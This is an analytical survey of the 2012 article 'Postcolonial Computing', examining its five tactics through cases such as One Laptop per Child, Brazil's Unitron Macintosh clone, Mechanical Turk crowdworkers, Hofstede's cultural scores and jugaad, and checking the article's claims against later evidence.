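# "Postcolonial Computing: A Tactical Survey" (2012) by Kavita Philip, Lilly Irani and Paul Dourish

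## What the article argues and how it grew out of a design paper

"Postcolonial Computing", by Kavita Philip, Lilly Irani and Paul Dourish, is an article about how computing moves around the world. It appeared in January 2012 in *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, a journal for the social study of science. The authors offer five "tactics", short instructions for examining a technology with attention to colonial history, labour and unequal power. They reject the familiar picture in which Western engineers invent computers and software and everyone else then receives them.

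All three authors worked at the University of California, Irvine. Philip studied the history of science and technology across national borders and had written the book *Civilizing Natures*. Irani was a doctoral candidate in informatics who studied how design methods moved between the United States, Europe and India. Dourish was a professor of informatics and the author of *Where the Action Is*, a 2001 book on how people interact with computers.

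### The fields and the two ideas under attack

The article falls between fields whose researchers seldom read each other's work. Science and technology studies (STS) is the social and historical study of how people make scientific knowledge and technologies. Human–computer interaction (HCI) is the study and design of the ways people use computers. Information and communication technology for development (ICT4D) covers projects that use computing to reduce poverty or promote development.

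The article takes its name from postcolonial studies, which examines how colonial relations of power and knowledge persist after formal colonial rule ends. Kirchhofer and Levihn-Kutzler (2025) explain in *Introduction—Postcolonial Modernity and Narratives of Science* that scholars in the field see the modern world as something colonisers and colonised produced together, on very unequal terms. These scholars have long disputed the idea that the West leads modernisation and its former colonies catch up.

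Philip, Irani and Dourish argue in particular against diffusionism and universalism. Diffusionism is the view that technology originates in a centre, usually the West, and spreads to places that adopt it. Universalism is the view that a model or design method applies everywhere, with local context added afterwards. The two views support each other, because if a method applies everywhere, the only thing left to study abroad is how well people adopt it.

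The standard statement of diffusionism for science is "The Spread of Western Science", a 1967 paper by the historian George Basalla. Kirchhofer and Levihn-Kutzler point out that diffusionism, oddly, treats science as both independent of culture and the property of one culture. Colonial officials used this combination. Thomas Macaulay, arguing for English education in India, praised English as the language of experimental science and dismissed spending on Arabic and Sanskrit colleges as a way to raise "champions of error".

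In his 2016 essay *Postcolonial Histories of Computing*, Prieto-Ñañez writes that historians of computing often inherit Basalla's model without saying so. He studies Colombia, where a prototype of a "national" personal computer emerged in 1984 from a network of electronic parts businesses. The project failed because American-trained computer engineers doubted it. A diffusionist history has no obvious place for that prototype, because in such a history computers come to Colombia from elsewhere.

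### The 2010 paper for designers

Irani, Vertesi and colleagues (2010) first developed the argument for a different audience in *Postcolonial Computing*, a paper for the HCI conference CHI. They asked designers to change how they think about culture, development, economic relations and knowledge, and gave a case from fieldwork or history for each of the four shifts. Philip and Dourish were among the five authors, with Janet Vertesi, also at Irvine, and Rebecca Grinter of Georgia Tech.

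The case about culture comes from a corporate internship. A company planned to sell a home sensor network for elderly people in Brazil, Russia, India and China, and wanted to know how people there thought about ageing. It had little money for travel, so it sent its intern, one of the authors, to immigrant families in a mid-sized American town. The families called themselves American in some contexts and foreign in others, and drew on networks in both countries, so they were poor examples of a national culture. The authors concluded that designers should see culture as something people keep producing in practice (a "generative" view) rather than as a fixed list of traits (a "taxonomic" one).

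On economic relations, they described how Apple pressed Brazil to treat a local clone of the Macintosh as piracy, and how activists in Peru argued for free software. The activists first said it would reduce dependence on transnational corporations, and later that it would secure public control over access to information. Neither argument has much to do with ease of use, which HCI researchers usually measure.

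The article's case about knowledge is a Skype call in February 2009. Researchers wanted Yolngu elders in northern Australia to teach university classes by video from their homelands. One researcher suggested that an elder discuss a story, the Turtle dreaming, with her brother on camera. She was open to the idea but saw two obstacles. Yolngu brothers and sisters observe an avoidance relationship, and she was on her classificatory grandmother's land, where she had no authority to tell that story. She could tell it at her home settlement, but the mobile signal there was bad. The right to tell the story depended on who was speaking and where she was, whereas designers tend to treat knowledge as something they can collect and carry away.

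Irani and colleagues then redescribed design under three headings. *Engagement* is the encounter between designers and the people they design for. Its methods depend on local conditions more than the people who use them notice. For example, participatory design, in which workers help specify the technology they will use, developed in Scandinavia, where unions already had a say in workplace decisions. *Articulation* is the step in which designers turn what they encountered into needs and requirements, often through devices such as personas, invented characters who stand in for users. *Translation* turns those requirements into technology.

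The article uses "translation" both in the linguistic sense of rendering something from one language into another and in the geometric sense of moving a figure from one place to another. It argues that when a design method is exported, somebody always has to translate it in the linguistic sense, for some purpose, and that the result is partial. People who export design methods assume that a method can be moved like a geometric figure and keep its meaning.

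### The water filter

The case about development shows most clearly what Philip, Irani and Dourish were trying to do. An American health organisation, called HealthWorks in the paper, wanted to reduce water-borne illness by building a commercial market for household water filters among poor Indians. It hired an Indian consultancy, D-Design, to place prototypes in homes. The lead designer said they needed a household that was fairly poor, drew its water from a dirty river, was often ill from it, and had no filter.

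The team drove hundreds of kilometres from village to village and found few such people. Villagers seemed content with their water, and some were proud of it. Few complained of illness from it, but many complained of health problems from too much fluoride in the wells, which the prototypes could not remove. At a debriefing, one designer cried, "Where is the poverty?!" and threw his head onto the table. The team then relaxed its criteria and recruited people who were curious about the filter and met a looser income requirement. HealthWorks chose not to pursue the fluoride problem.

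Irani and colleagues explain that choice by HealthWorks's practice of adapting products that companies had already developed for richer markets. These included cheap filters for bacteria. A fluoride filter would have needed longer research, for a problem that looked less universal. They describe the project as running backwards, because it started with a device, then identified a need to match it, and then looked for people who had that need.

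The authors draw several criticisms of development work from this one project, and the evidence for them is uneven. They follow the anthropologist James Ferguson, who found that World Bank reports on Lesotho recommended agricultural technology to farmers who had lost their arable land to settlers. On this view, treating poverty as a technical problem hides its political causes. The water filter is a reasonable example, since Indian activists were already campaigning for a public solution to the fluoride problem. The authors also argue that HealthWorks's plan repeated colonial patterns of trade and disempowered villagers by making them consumers. They base this mostly on an analogy with the anthropologist Arturo Escobar's history of development, and they concede that such projects do not necessarily disempower anyone. The paper also reports what villagers said about their health without water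 tests or medical records, so HealthWorks may have been right about the bacteria.

In *Chasing Innovation*, Irani (2019) wrote more bluntly about what looks like the same project. In a chapter on empathy as a designer's virtue, excerpted in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, she writes that people wanted fluoride filtration and that the organisation and its designers "recoded" that want.

Others did take up the problem. The Mittal Institute (2019), Harvard's South Asia centre, describes a foundation that makes low-cost activated alumina filters and distributes them to villages in Madhya Pradesh, while researchers develop a cheaper version from bauxite. Engineers could therefore work on the villagers' complaint, which supports the charge that HealthWorks passed over a real need but also complicates the contrast between technical fixes and political solutions.

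### What changed by 2012

Philip and colleagues do not cite the CHI paper, and the only item from that conference in their reference list is a study of people who do small paid tasks online. But the wording the two texts share shows that the article grew out of the paper. Both call translation in design "purposeful, partial, and situated". Both explain the generative view of culture with the same list of cultures that one person may belong to, in the same order. The article also repeats the paper's account of the Macintosh clone almost word for word.

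The 2010 paper describes Peruvian open source as both an appropriation of Western methods and "a response to contemporary conditions surrounding intellectual property". The 2012 article makes nearly the same statement about the Brazilian clone, repeating the quoted phrase. It may be true of both, but the reuse is odd in an article whose fifth tactic is to begin with particulars.

The 2012 article drops much of the design paper, including the water filter, the internship, the Skype call, and engagement and articulation as named stages of design. It also addresses new readers and takes on a larger subject. The 2010 paper noted in one sentence that cheap labour and mining in Asia and Africa lie behind cheaper computers. The 2012 article includes the women who assemble laptops, online pieceworkers and the toxic chemicals of chip manufacture in its argument, and it opens with One Laptop per Child,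 a project to supply low-cost laptops to poor children. Mongili, in an article accepted in December 2025, identifies this concern with materials as what STS can give to postcolonial studies, which in its classical form often keeps to language and representation.

Philip, Irani and Dourish use "postcolonial computing" to mean both computing as it exists in a world shaped by colonial history and their way of questioning that computing. They name product design for "emerging" markets, ICT4D and the global division of computing labour as areas where the postcolonial condition is easy to see, but it affects everyone. Irani and colleagues had already written that postcolonial conditions affect China and Sweden as much as India or Kenya.

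Philip and colleagues deny that design "there" differs fundamentally from design "here", since each place has many divisions of its own and people innovate in both. They also say they do not want to take Western methods, as if these were free of culture, and adapt them for people who supposedly have a great deal of it. They criticise methods as well as products. HCI researchers had accepted by then that an interface can be culturally specific, but most still thought of the methods behind it as universal. The criticism of methods is the strongest of these points, because a designer can localise every icon and never ask whether a usability test means the same thing in another country.

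Their complaint about STS is similar. STS scholars had shown that scientific truth depends on local practices, but mainly by studying European and American laboratories. When they turned to other places, they tended to add cases without changing their models, a habit Philip and her co-authors call "mix and stir". They also borrow the term "semiotic formalism" from Warwick Anderson, a historian of medicine, to criticize theory that uses the word "local" but leaves out the history and people of the place it refers to. Philip and her co-authors want places such as India and Brazil to change the questions scholars ask, rather than serve as values for a variable.

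The complaint was still being made in 2017, when John Law and Wen-yuan Lin argued that Euro-American STS produces the theories while scholars elsewhere do the case studies, according to *This Way Does Not Come to the Point*, a published comment on their article. *Postcolonial Computing* only partly escapes this criticism. Philip, Irani and Dourish name Frantz Fanon and Gayatri Spivak in a note, but they take the concepts for their argument mostly from Heidegger, Foucault, Donna Haraway and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, and their cases from Brazil, India and Aboriginal Australia.

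The remedy is also open to doubt. Philip, Irani and Dourish treat all design as hybridisation, a mixing of practices from different places, an emphasis they share with Anderson. In *Postcolonial technoscience revisited*, Hu (2024) argues that scholars who look for hybridity everywhere to defeat universal claims may themselves universalise a liberal idea of what it is to act.

### The complexity objection

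Philip and colleagues raise the most practical objection themselves. Every discipline has ways of setting aside problems too complex for its methods, and a critic who expects designers to consider history, trade law, factory labour and the politics of knowledge before making anything may have produced a "non-computable problem". Their imaginary objector goes further and calls the whole exercise sabotage, an intellectual clog thrown into the machine. They also grant that designers would be justified in asking for a road map.

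Philip, Irani and Dourish offer tactics rather than a new general method, which would be another universal model. A strategy, in the sense they take from Foucault, is vast and coherent, while a tactic is a piecemeal, local intervention that someone makes within relations of dominance when an opening appears. A designer can therefore start from the object in front of her, without first understanding the whole system, and ask a question that her training would normally lead her to skip.

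This answers part of the objection. It gives her a starting point but no rule for stopping, and Philip, Irani and Dourish describe their approach as one that "expands the scope of what one needs to know", which is roughly what the objector feared. The water-filter case suggests that the difficulty may instead lie in finding a client willing to change the project. D-Design's team learned about the fluoride through ordinary fieldwork, without any postcolonial theory, but it had no such client, and none of the tactics gives a designer a way to get one.

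The reply also gives no test of whether a tactic has worked. Philip, Irani and Dourish say that tactics lead to "other narratives", which are partial and open to question, and they count that instability as a strength. But a reader who uses a tactic to produce a new narrative cannot tell from the article whether it is better than the old one, or what would count as failure.

They had some reason to be wary of tests. Khovanskaya, Baumer and Sengers, in *Double Binds and Double Blinds*, a 2015 paper on critical work in HCI, observe that researchers in the field usually establish that a system "works" by evaluating it with human participants. They argue from three of their own projects that meeting this standard can hamstring the criticism a project set out to make. Yet they also describe a way of judging such work without a universal yardstick. Sengers and two collaborators built Affector,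 a video link between two friends' offices that distorted the picture according to sensor readings, as a way to convey mood. The friends kept a diary, a third collaborator acted as outside evaluator, and the team's report told how the system came to count as a success or a failure for the people living with it. Philip and her co-authors could have asked for something that modest and local. Instead the reader gets the tactics themselves, which in plain words are these:

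1. Ask what labour, materials, laws and money make a technology possible, and why people take some of them for granted.
2. When a set of rules about technology takes hold, look at the work it shuts out.
3. When someone claims an inherent difference of culture or technology, examine both in the same way, then question the line between them.
4. When knowledge seems to flow from the centre outward, look for movement in other directions.
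5. Begin with particular circumstances, and do not add them later to a supposedly universal model.

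## Hidden labour, ownership and context: tactics 1, 2 and 5

The first, second and fifth tactics each start from something that the usual account of a technology leaves out. Usual accounts of a laptop omit the people who assemble it, those of invention law omit copying and repair, and those of an online service omit the workers inside it. Philip and colleagues say they tell their cases "anecdotally", to show what questions a tactic can raise. Later research and older records make it possible to check some of the cases.

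### The laptop and the women who assembled it

The first tactic is to ask what makes a technology possible, and Philip and her co-authors illustrate it with One Laptop per Child. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began the project and planned to sell governments cheap, rugged laptops in bulk for schools. Many governments pulled out because they found the final machine too expensive or too risky, and the project turned to donors in richer countries, who could buy one laptop for themselves and one for a child abroad.

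A 30-second advertisement from December 2008 was aimed at these donors. It shows Asian and African children bent over manual work, then an African boy firing an automatic weapon at glass bottles while a narrator says that kids learn fast. It then shows boys in collared shirts absorbed in green laptops, and the narrator urges viewers to give them the right tools. Philip and colleagues read the film as a promise that a laptop alone can move a child from labour or violence into middle-class office work.

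Philip, Irani and Dourish list questions that the film leaves out. Is the boy with the gun caught up in a conflict over water? Do the working children earn cash for commercial seed, and how does that depend on who owns the land? What labour conditions make such a cheap laptop possible? The film reduces all these situations to a single figure, "the underdeveloped child". The criticism is fair, but the article does not answer the questions either. Philip, Irani and Dourish say that answers would take research in particular places, and they do not identify the places in the film. They are guessing about the water conflict, and nothing they report rules out that the boy was an actor.

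Philip, Irani and Dourish pursue the question about labour furthest, using two photographs printed side by side. One shows two girls using the laptop. The other shows women on an assembly line, and was staged to celebrate the machine's move from design into manufacture. A typical story of how the girls got their laptop would feature Nicholas Negroponte, who led the project, along with open-source programmers and hard bargaining with hardware firms, and would leave the women in the background. Philip and her co-authors explain this with Heidegger's term "standing reserve", which they use for things that people keep on call and therefore stop noticing, as engineers can with the women's labour because it is always available.

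The photograph shows only that people assemble the laptops, which was already known. The article does not report wages, hours or injuries at the factory, and it quotes none of the women. A note describes chip workers who have been harmed by arsenic and acids and who often earn a few dollars an hour, but a chip plant and a laptop assembly line are different workplaces. The tactic produces a good research question here, but the article does not investigate it.

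Economists have tested the promise in the advertisement. *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, by Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues, reports that the programme reached 40 countries, and that a first large experiment in Peru found no effect on academic performance or primary enrolment after 15 months. *Laptops in the long run*, by Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025), reports ten-year results from a randomised evaluation of 531 rural primary schools. It found no significant effect on academic performance, completion of primary or secondary school, or university enrolment.

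There was some evidence of harm. The Cato Institute's *Does Providing Laptops Improve Educational Outcomes?* quotes the study as finding that the share of primary pupils who moved up a grade fell by 1 percentage point between 2009 and 2016. Teachers' digital skills did not improve significantly despite lengthy training.

These results count heavily against the advertisement. Finishing school and entering university are the main routes to the office work it hints at, and ten years is long enough that any late benefits should have appeared. But the trial did not compare the laptops with a project that started from local history and needs, so its results do not show whether the approach Philip and colleagues prefer would have done better.

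The trial also cannot test what the first tactic says about labour, because it compared schools that received laptops with schools that did not, and the assembly line lies outside that comparison. Even a large rise in test scores would have left the questions about the women's pay and conditions unanswered. The economists reached their negative result with random assignment and school records, without asking about colonial history. The tactic is useful for asking what harm the laptops do to other people, but finding out whether they teach children requires the trial.

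### The Macintosh clone

The second tactic looks at the work that a set of rules excludes. Philip and colleagues return here to the Brazilian Macintosh clone from the 2010 paper.

In the 1970s and 1980s, Brazil gave firms that designed machines in the country privileged access to its computer market. Unitron, a São Paulo company, reverse engineered the Macintosh by working out how the finished machine functioned and building another that did the same things. Its machine was nicknamed "Mac de periferia", the Mac from the periphery. Apple had no intellectual property protection for the Macintosh in Brazil. According to the article, Apple used its economic strength to recast this work as immoral piracy, though Brazilians had once seen it as a nationalist and anti-colonial achievement.

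Xerox sued Apple in 1989, claiming that the Macintosh derived from the Star, a computer developed at Xerox's research centre. Philip and her co-authors use the story to ask how anything comes to count as new. People know about the Macintosh's debt to the Star because those who remembered the Star had the connections to make themselves heard. An inventor without such connections might lose an idea to a large company and leave no record of it.

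Philip, Irani and Dourish support the point with Lucy Suchman, who had studied engineers and workers at Xerox. In a 2002 paper she argued that "professional design" excludes the work of integrating, configuring, customising, maintaining and redesigning machines where people use them. Her stronger claim is that local improvisation produces new technologies as well as fitting finished ones into new places.

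The article takes its facts from a 2005 paper by Ivan da Costa Marques, a scholar of computing at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. His earlier account, *Uma História Suficientemente Respeitável sobre Novos Espaços de Possibilidade* (2004), draws on government reports, press coverage and an interview, and it supports the legal point. Unitron applied for permission to make the clone in November 1985. The government's informatics secretariat asked two universities, including Marques's own, for technical reports. Both concluded that Unitron had done reverse engineering and had not copied Apple's circuits and programs. In November 1987 the secretariat noted that Apple had registered no Macintosh patent in Brazil and could no longer do so, and it recommended approval.

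Brazil passed a software law in December 1987, and the secretariat asked Unitron for more information. In March 1988 it rejected the clone on the ground that Unitron had begun selling it too early. Unitron changed the machine and its case and reapplied, but was rejected again for "technical deficiencies". It appealed to a national council of eight ministers' delegates and eight representatives of civil society. All seven civil representatives who attended voted for Unitron. One minister abstained and the others voted against, and the chairman's casting vote decided the appeal against Unitron, eight to seven. Apple hired lobbyists but never sued.

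Marques also describes Brazilian opposition to Unitron that the 2012 article leaves out. Brazilian PC makers feared Unitron's success and privately accused it of immoral behaviour. Senior officials took up the argument that the problem was "moral and not legal". One large manufacturer belonged to a close friend of President José Sarney, and the day before the vote the science minister said that everything would depend on Sarney's instructions. So Brazilian companies with their own machines to sell backed the charge of immorality, while much of organised civil society took Unitron's side. Philip and colleagues write of Apple "realigning Brazilian notions" of authorship with American ones, which makes Brazil sound more united than it was, both before and after.

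American pressure on Brazil went beyond Apple's complaint. In a statement of 13 November 1987 in the Reagan Library (1987), President Reagan announced tariffs to offset lost sales that he put at $105 million, without naming Apple or Unitron. His immediate grievance was Brazil's refusal to license software from an American company, which the Los Angeles Times report *Will Keep Computer Import Limits--Brazil* identifies as Microsoft. Reagan had opened his investigation in September 1985, two months before Unitron applied. Another statement in the Reagan Library (1987) shows that Brazil's lower house had passed a software copyright bill by June 1987.

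The clone still mattered to the dispute. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, judged at the time that reports of the clone's coming approval would make the demand for sanctions hard to resist. It seems most likely that the trade conflict had begun before Unitron became involved and that Apple used it to its advantage.

It is harder to settle whether Unitron honestly reverse-engineered the ROM, the chip that holds a computer's permanent built-in software. Rosen's *The 1980s Trade War between Brasil… and Apple* reports Apple's charge that Unitron had copied most of the ROM and altered a few bytes. Rainer Brockerhoff, a consultant who wrote much of Unitron's replacement ROM, told Low End Mac in *Unitron Mac 512* that his team wrote new code and that Apple had examined an early prototype that used a real Apple ROM for testing.

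In a memoir, *Unitron Mac 512*, Jecel Mattos de Assumpcao Jr, a competitor whom Unitron later hired, recalls that the company was still in the early stages of debugging its own ROM when the project ended. If he is right, many of the machines that people saw working probably ran Apple's software. That would not have made them illegal in Brazil when Unitron first applied, but it would weaken the article's clear contrast between creative Brazilian engineering and an American accusation of piracy.

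The same memoir contains better evidence for Suchman's claim than anything in the article. Assumpcao had designed a computer around the same processor, and he thought the Macintosh wasted time whenever the processor had to wait for memory. He offered to speed up Unitron's clone by reprogramming some of its chips, which Unitron's engineers believed was impossible. His version ran a memory-heavy test 35 percent faster, and in 1992 he found that it beat Apple's newer Mac Classic by 23 percent on a similar test.

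But his explanation makes it harder to celebrate copying. In three hours he reached a point that had taken Unitron's team three months, and he attributed this to designing afresh, while they were copying, even though the machine he improved was itself a product of copying. In South Korea, copying and improvement seem to have been more closely linked. *Vernacular Technical Practices Beyond the Imitative/Innovative Boundary* traces how technicians at a Seoul electronics market cloned the Apple II in the early 1980s and helped to build the country's computer industry.

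The tactic can also be applied to Brazil's own rules, which Philip and colleagues do not examine in the same way. The secretariat refused to let Unitron import 3.5-inch disk drives and wanted it to use older Brazilian-made ones, so a company with fewer than 100 employees promised to build a drive factory. Eiras (2025), in *A Reserva de Mercado e o Nascimento da Indústria de Microinformática*, concludes that the protected market encouraged Brazilian computer firms but also brought technological delay, high prices and widespread piracy. Philip and colleagues' account of the policy leaves out the Brazilian buyers who paid those prices.

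### The workers inside the computer

The fifth tactic, starting from particular circumstances, is the most ambitious of the three. Philip and colleagues hold that nobody can complete a universal model by adding such circumstances afterwards, because they were part of what the model describes from the start.

"Postcolonial Computing" uses the example of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where employers post large numbers of small tasks, such as labelling an image, for a few cents each. Amazon named it after an eighteenth-century chess-playing automaton with a human player hidden inside. Software developers can send a task to the site much as they would call a program, and a person does it. Amazon treats the workers as contractors, so they have no right to a minimum wage. According to the paper, the technology press excuses the low pay by saying that many people do the tasks for fun and that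 the rest presumably live in poorer countries.

The paper counters this excuse with a survey in which 15 percent of workers always or sometimes relied on the site "to make basic ends meet", and adds that a larger proportion of such workers were in the United States. The survey does not quite support this. *Who are the Crowdworkers?* (Ross, Irani and colleagues, 2010) gives the overall figure as about 18 percent, with about 27 percent among Indian workers and 14 percent among Americans. Indians made up 36 percent of the respondents in November 2009, so about 10 in every 100 respondents were Indians who relied on the income. Even if all the other respondents were American, only about 9 in every 100 would have been Americans who relied on it.

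The mistake is surprising, since Irani worked on both texts. It also affects the argument, because the survey mainly found that the workforce was shifting towards young, educated Indians, which is closer to the press's assumption than the article suggests. The excuse still fails, because one American worker in seven needed the money and Indian workers earned an average of $1.58 an hour, about three quarters of the Indian minimum wage. All these figures are rough, since respondents chose to take the survey and were paid ten cents for it.

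Suppose a researcher builds a system in which workers label photographs. She could report its accuracy, speed and cost per image, then add a paragraph about fair pay. If she starts from the workers instead, she treats the cost per image as a wage from the first page, and she has to ask who set it and what happens when an employer refuses to pay. Ross and colleagues observe that in such a system, the usual aim of low operating costs puts direct pressure on pay.

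The claim that context cannot come later looks too strong if we consider only wages, since the researcher could add a minimum payment to her finished system and it would still work. But HCI researchers also use the site to test interfaces, and a worker there can take part in one study after another for income. Ross and his co-authors ask how this affects the validity of the experiments. If practised, paid participants respond differently from other people, the labour arrangement has changed the result, and adding a paragraph on ethics at the end of the paper will not correct it.

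Irani also collaborated with these workers to change the site. *Ethics and Tactics*, which she wrote with Six Silberman and Joel Ross, argues that the abstraction that gives researchers access to thousands of workers with a click also hides the workers' practical problems. She and Silberman collected workers' complaints about unfair rejections, slow payment and low wages in a "bill of rights", and built Turkopticon, a browser tool that lets workers review employers. AI companies now rely on similar work, in which people label data and rate models' answers. Writers on decolonial AI discuss these people as "ghost workers".

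Philip and colleagues apply the same reasoning to materials. They quote a 1997 book which reports that making one 55-pound computer in 1995 generated 139 pounds of waste and used 7,300 gallons of water and 2,300 kilowatt-hours of energy. The figures illustrate that information uses physical resources and creates waste, but they were already old in 2012 and describe a heavy machine, so they are of little use for assessing the small laptop with which the article begins.

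The only evidence Philip, Irani and Dourish offer for the years since then is the "green" claims in computer advertising, which they take as a sign that waste and resource use have fallen. This trust in advertising is strange because the article opens with a critique of an advertisement. They are more persuasive when they complain that reports on the environmental damage caused by computers and reports on their labour politics usually appear separately. The chemicals in a chip plant can injure workers and also leave the plant as toxic waste, and someone who read only one kind of report would learn about only one of these harms.

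## Cultural difference and the direction of knowledge: tactics 3 and 4

When a computing project that spans several countries goes wrong, the people who run it often blame culture. The third tactic gives them a way to check that explanation. The fourth addresses the related belief that useful knowledge starts in rich countries and travels to poor ones.

### Culture as a set of scores

Philip and colleagues use the third tactic to challenge the taxonomic view of culture, which treats culture as a fixed list of traits. The psychologist Geert Hofstede gave this view its most popular form. In BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture*, he recalls starting in the 1970s with more than 100,000 questionnaires from IBM employees in 40 countries. He first tried to compare individuals, but found that the answers made much more sense when he compared national averages.

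In the later version of his model, at least 76 countries have a score from 0 to 100 on each of six dimensions. "Power distance" describes how a society deals with inequality, and "individualism" describes how loosely people belong to groups such as the family. The other four cover uncertainty about the future, the emotional roles of men and women, whether people direct their efforts toward the long or short term, and how freely they enjoy life.

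Hofstede's country scores appealed to designers because a company launching a product in ten countries can seldom afford fieldwork in all of them, and a table of scores offers a comparison for the price of a book. The scores also correlate with other facts about countries. Hofstede counts more than 400 significant correlations for the first five dimensions. For example, people in more individualist countries tend to be wealthier, walk faster and use the word "I" more often.

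Hofstede himself raises the main statistical objection. He warns that his dimensions describe societies, and that applying them to individuals is an "ecological fallacy". Suppose the average answers to two survey questions are both 70 in one country and both 30 in another. Between the countries, the two answers rise together. But if half the people in the first country answered 80 and 60, and the other half 60 and 80, then a person there who scores high on one question scores low on the other. Hofstede reports that the questions behind his dimensions usually do not correlate across individuals, and may even correlate in reverse. A designer who treats a national score as a description of "the Indian user" makes this mistake.

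In *Fashion founded on a flaw*, McSweeney (2013) extends the warning to consumer segments and organisations, the groups a design team usually cares about. He calls descriptions of these groups based on national values "invalid and misleading", partly because they ignore causes unrelated to national culture. In *What national culture dimension scores for individuals tell us about people*, researchers who work with the model also acknowledge the practical difficulty that "people communicate, not countries", and they calculate scores on two dimensions for 44,000 individuals.

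In *Postcolonial interculturality* (2009), Irani and Dourish suggested that postcolonial studies might serve research on intercultural collaboration better than Hofstede's dimensions, because it treats culture as always changing. Irani and colleagues developed the point a year later, arguing that a national score describes a culture at one moment, while designers want to change what people do. Software that makes small loans to villagers easier to manage can also shift power within a household, and a score measured before the software arrived is of little use for understanding that shift.

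Hofstede can partly answer this by separating values from symbols and rituals. He thinks children learn values before the age of ten and societies take generations to change them, while symbols and rituals change faster. New lending habits could therefore spread with little change in the scores. But this answer concedes a good deal to his critics, because designers mostly work on habits.

The generative view starts from those habits. One person takes part in several cultures at once, through work, class and kinship as well as nationality. If Indonesians interpret the world in similar ways, Irani and colleagues write, that is "a phenomenon in need of explanation". A designer with the taxonomic view asks what Indonesians are like and fits the product to the answer, while a designer with the generative view asks how particular people make sense of a loan on a phone as they begin to use it, and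 expects their understanding to change.

The generative view takes more work to apply, because a designer learns nothing from it until she has done the fieldwork. A team that has to choose one default setting for a whole country is deciding for a population, so an average is the right kind of information, even if it predicts little about any one user. Averages of behaviour, such as how many people share a phone, are probably a safer guide than averages of values, because the team has to guess less to get from the number to a design. Philip and colleagues make a strong case against using national scores to explain people, but they do not compare an interface based on those scores with one based on fieldwork, so they have not shown that the scores make a bad first guess.

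### Erin's sales leads

The third tactic borrows the idea of symmetry from STS, where researchers explain beliefs they consider true by the same kinds of causes as beliefs they consider false. A researcher who explains an Indian employee's choices by culture must also explain an American manager's choices that way. She then asks whether culture and technology were separate in the first place.

Philip and colleagues illustrate this with "Erin", a business analyst at a large American internet company. The company had asked employees in India to find upgrade leads, meaning existing customers who might benefit from a higher level of service. After a few weeks the American team was disappointed because the customers' websites were not "well designed", their technology was not "exciting", and their brands were unfamiliar. The team could not explain what it wanted well enough to get better leads,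 so it gave its Indian colleagues formal, quantitative tasks that left less room for ambiguity. Erin concluded that the Indians were "strong at math" but weaker where work required "some gut judgment".

Erin was repeating a common stereotype of Asians as technically able but lacking business intuition. The details of her story suggest another explanation. The Americans worked at headquarters, so they decided what a good lead was. Their standard included whether they had heard of a brand, which they could judge at a glance and a colleague in India could not. When the Indian team missed a standard that nobody had managed to explain, the Americans blamed poor judgment, though they could as easily have blamed poor instructions. They then took away the work that called for judgment. This left the Indian employees few chances to show any, so their daily work seemed to confirm Erin's belief about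 them.

A symmetrical account also examines the American side, because a taste for certain websites is as cultural as anything the Indian team did. The example also casts doubt on the division between culture and technology, since a "lead", a seemingly neutral item in a sales process, contained the preferences of the people at headquarters. Philip and her co-authors claim more broadly that technologies help create the categories people use to explain technology. Radio, for example, helped people imagine themselves as members of a nation.

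All this rests on one anecdote, which, like the others, is meant to raise questions. Philip and colleagues do not report whether any of the rejected businesses would have bought the upgrade. If the Americans' choices had sold better, Erin would have had some evidence for her "gut judgment", although it might still have been mostly familiarity with the American market. The company could have compared sales by offering the upgrade to customers on both lists.

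Other researchers have better evidence that status can produce what looks like a national trait. In *Organizational Communication*, Paul Leonardi summarises a year of observation at a car company. Mexican crash-test engineers there usually asked colleagues for advice, reused old computer models and followed the company's guidelines, and they freely told engineers in India that they did. But they saw American engineers as ranking above them and believed the Americans worked alone and from scratch, so they told the Americans that they worked that way too. The Americans did not actually work this way. They wondered why the Mexicans ignored standard practice, came to see them as incapable, and in several cases vowed not to work with them again. The observers could compare what the engineers did with what they said they did, which nobody can do for Erin's colleagues.

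Upadhya's *Management of Culture and Managing through Culture* describes a situation closer to Erin's. She interviewed Indian software engineers and their managers in Bangalore and Europe. Managers and clients complained that the engineers were passive and needed constant direction, yet many of the companies controlled them rigidly from above. People on both sides also attributed the engineers' long hours to Indian culture. Upadhya attributes them largely to how companies organise outsourced projects and to the pressure on newcomers to the industry to prove themselves.

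The companies paid for training in cultural difference, much of it based on Hofstede. At one five-day workshop in Bangalore, a trainer advised engineers to adopt the more direct and methodical style of the "global" workplace. A participant asked why other people should not adopt the Indian style instead. The trainer had presented her advice as a matter of culture, but she now justified it by American power, replying that the engineers had no choice because the United States dominates the corporate world.

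Levina and Vaast, in *Innovating or Doing as Told?* (2008), studied a financial firm that sent software work to India, Russia and elsewhere. Company practices largely overcame differences between organisations, but differences between countries still hindered collaboration. Some managers in the firm's home country used their position and resources to reduce the status gap, and their teams worked together effectively. Erin's managers had the same kind of authority but used it to narrow the Indian team's job.

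### Jugaad

People also make flattering claims about cultural difference, which a corollary to the third tactic addresses. According to the corollary, researchers should give indigenous or "native" technology the same standing as Western science, and not treat it as the product of a pure and separate culture. Philip and colleagues use the example of jugaad, an Indian word for an improvised fix.

Jugaad is the practice of getting something to work with whatever materials and contacts are at hand, such as by patching up a scooter or rescuing an obsolete phone. It has also become a national brand. Nasscom, the Indian software industry's association, presents it as a business style that grew out of scarcity and is becoming more "analytical" and "strategic". Bloggers, business authors and designers have looked to it for a kind of innovation they can call characteristically Indian, and one newspaper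 columnist wondered whether Indians have a "jugaad gene".

The word "jugaad" is applied to very different things. A journalist quoted in the paper uses it for an Indian post office service that prints an email for ten rupees and delivers it by hand, usually within a day, to someone who may not have electricity. People have found it useful to call both this fixed-price national service and a patched-up scooter jugaad, though the two have little else in common.

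Philip and colleagues refuse to dismiss jugaad as mere tinkering, because that would repeat the narrow definition of "real" innovation that excluded Unitron's engineers. They also refuse to treat it as inborn. Designers everywhere improvise with existing parts, and no single style represents a country as varied as India. The columnist's appeal to a gene is also a poor explanation. If scarcity produces jugaad, poor people in other countries should improvise too, and Indians should do less of it as they get richer, neither of which we would expect if the cause were genetic.

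Philip, Irani and Dourish are more interested in what people gain by using the word "jugaad". They mention "strategic essentialism", which means presenting a group as if it had one shared nature because it is useful to do so. An Indian company that describes jugaad as innovation can claim both to do what Silicon Valley does and to do something that only Indians can. That is sensible marketing, but a scholar who repeats it as a description of Indians is treating a marketing claim as a research finding.

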